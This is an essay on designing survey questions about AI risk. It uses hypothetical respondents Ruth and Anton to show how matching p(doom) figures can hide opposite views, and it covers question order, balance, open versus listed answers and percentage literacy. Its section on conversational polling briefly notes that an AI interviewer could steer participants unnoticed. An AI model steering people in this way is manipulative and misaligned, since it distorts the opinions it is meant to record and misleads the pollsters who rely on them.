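If a journalist defined p(doom) as the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, Ruth and Anton would both answer 20%. Ruth thinks extinction is nine times as likely as Anton does (18% against 2%), but she still expects AI to be good overall. She thinks that, compared with a world without AI, people would live far better if they kept control and about as well if they lost it. Her total is 18% of −100 plus 80% of +40, or +14. Anton expects small gains if humans keep control and misery if they don't. His total is 2% of −100 plus 18% of −50 plus 80% of +10, or −3.

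They also disagree about the policy. Ruth thinks the tests would catch the most dangerous systems and cut the risk of extinction to 8%. Anton thinks the tests would reassure governments, which would then hand decisions to AI more quickly, so he raises his estimate of the chance of lost control to 28%. A campaigner who knew only their p(doom) might expect them to vote the same way on a testing law.

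A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's suggestion warns that two people who meet at a party and both give "seven" as an average will probably assume they agree, although the numbers behind their averages may not overlap at all. They might have understood each other better without exchanging averages.

The totals are optional, so someone who thinks no expected benefit could justify risking other people's lives can answer the questions and refuse to add anything up. Averaging Ruth's +14 with Anton's −3 would be a mistake, because each measured value against their own view of how bad extinction is.

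The set also has a weakness, because it begins with two disasters. A pollster could check how much the order matters by asking half the sample first about the chance that humans are alive and in control.

### When the evidence is one-sided

A question that offers equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable answers about AI might make the outcome seem more uncertain than it is. Similarly, a television debate that gave equal time to a doctor and a tobacco lobbyist would make the dangers of smoking seem more doubtful than they are.

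But balanced options can still produce lopsided results. A pollster can ask whether smoking does more good or more harm to people's health, and nearly everyone will answer "harm". All five American surveys that Roser compared allowed positive answers, yet negative answers outnumbered them in each. The objection is stronger for background information. Metaculus asks question writers to represent topics "fairly, proportionately", and if nearly all the evidence points one way, two paragraphs of equal length are not proportionate. For established facts, such as how well an AI system detected tumours in a trial, the background should follow the evidence. But the question is about AI's effect over the next century, and a pollster who summarised the evidence on that would be supplying part of the answer, so it would be safer to give only definitions.

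### Choosing what to ask

A pollster who treats good and bad answers equally still decides which subjects people have to think about. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words mentioned it. Just 8% of voters who saw the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't see it.

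The same criticism applies to the proposed set. Two of its four questions are about extinction and control, so anyone who cares most about biased hiring software or the electricity that data centres use may feel that the pollster has already decided what matters. They would be partly right, because the set is meant to be neutral between "good" and "bad" but not between topics. An open question at the start, such as "What do you think will be the most important effect of AI, good or bad?", would show what people had in mind before they saw the list. People who disagree about AI could also write the questionnaire together, though they would still have to leave out most of what each of them wanted.

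### Who can answer

Exact questions can exclude some people. AAPOR recommends short, simple questions because knowledge and literacy vary widely, and the proposed set is not very short or simple. Experts can lose patience too. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* counted 25 question marks in the poll and said a proper response would take many hours.

Percentages are a particular problem. Axios explains that an AI researcher may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while people outside the labs hear a warning, since almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that nobody can check such numbers against a track record. The percentages are still useful for comparing opinions, such as Ruth's and Anton's, as long as nobody treats them as measurements of the danger.

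Conversation may suit many people better. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), researchers instructed an AI agent to ask participants about one thing at a time and never to ask for specific percentages. A similar interviewer, human or AI, could ask Anton, "Which worries you more, everyone dying or people losing control for good?" and then, "Why?" His answers would be harder to add up than percentages, but they would show most of what separates him from Ruth. However, an AI interviewer could steer people without anyone noticing, and it would be an odd choice for asking whether people trust AI. A pollster could randomly assign some participants to a human interviewer and compare the answers.

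### One verdict for everything called AI

Some people doubt that an overall verdict means much, since AI is many different things. In one questionnaire, Pew asks about AI's impact on society and whether respondents own a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum cleaner that uses AI. Before either question, it asks what type of AI first comes to mind. Someone who thinks of a robot vacuum and someone who thinks of a swarm of hacking agents could both answer "somewhat positive" or "very negative" while judging different things.

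For most decisions, narrower questions are more useful. A hospital needs to know whether a particular system reads scans accurately, and a school needs to know whether a particular AI tutor helps children learn. Neither would learn much from a verdict on AI as a whole.

Extinction and permanent loss of control are exceptions, because they would affect every use of AI at once. If one system killed everyone, the accurate scans and helpful tutors would be lost too, so nobody can judge those uses entirely separately from that risk. How much an overall verdict matters therefore depends partly on how likely someone thinks these outcomes are. A person who puts both close to zero can reasonably decline to give an overall verdict and ask about hospitals and schools instead, but Ruth and Anton can't, because each of them thinks there is a one-in-five chance of such an outcome.
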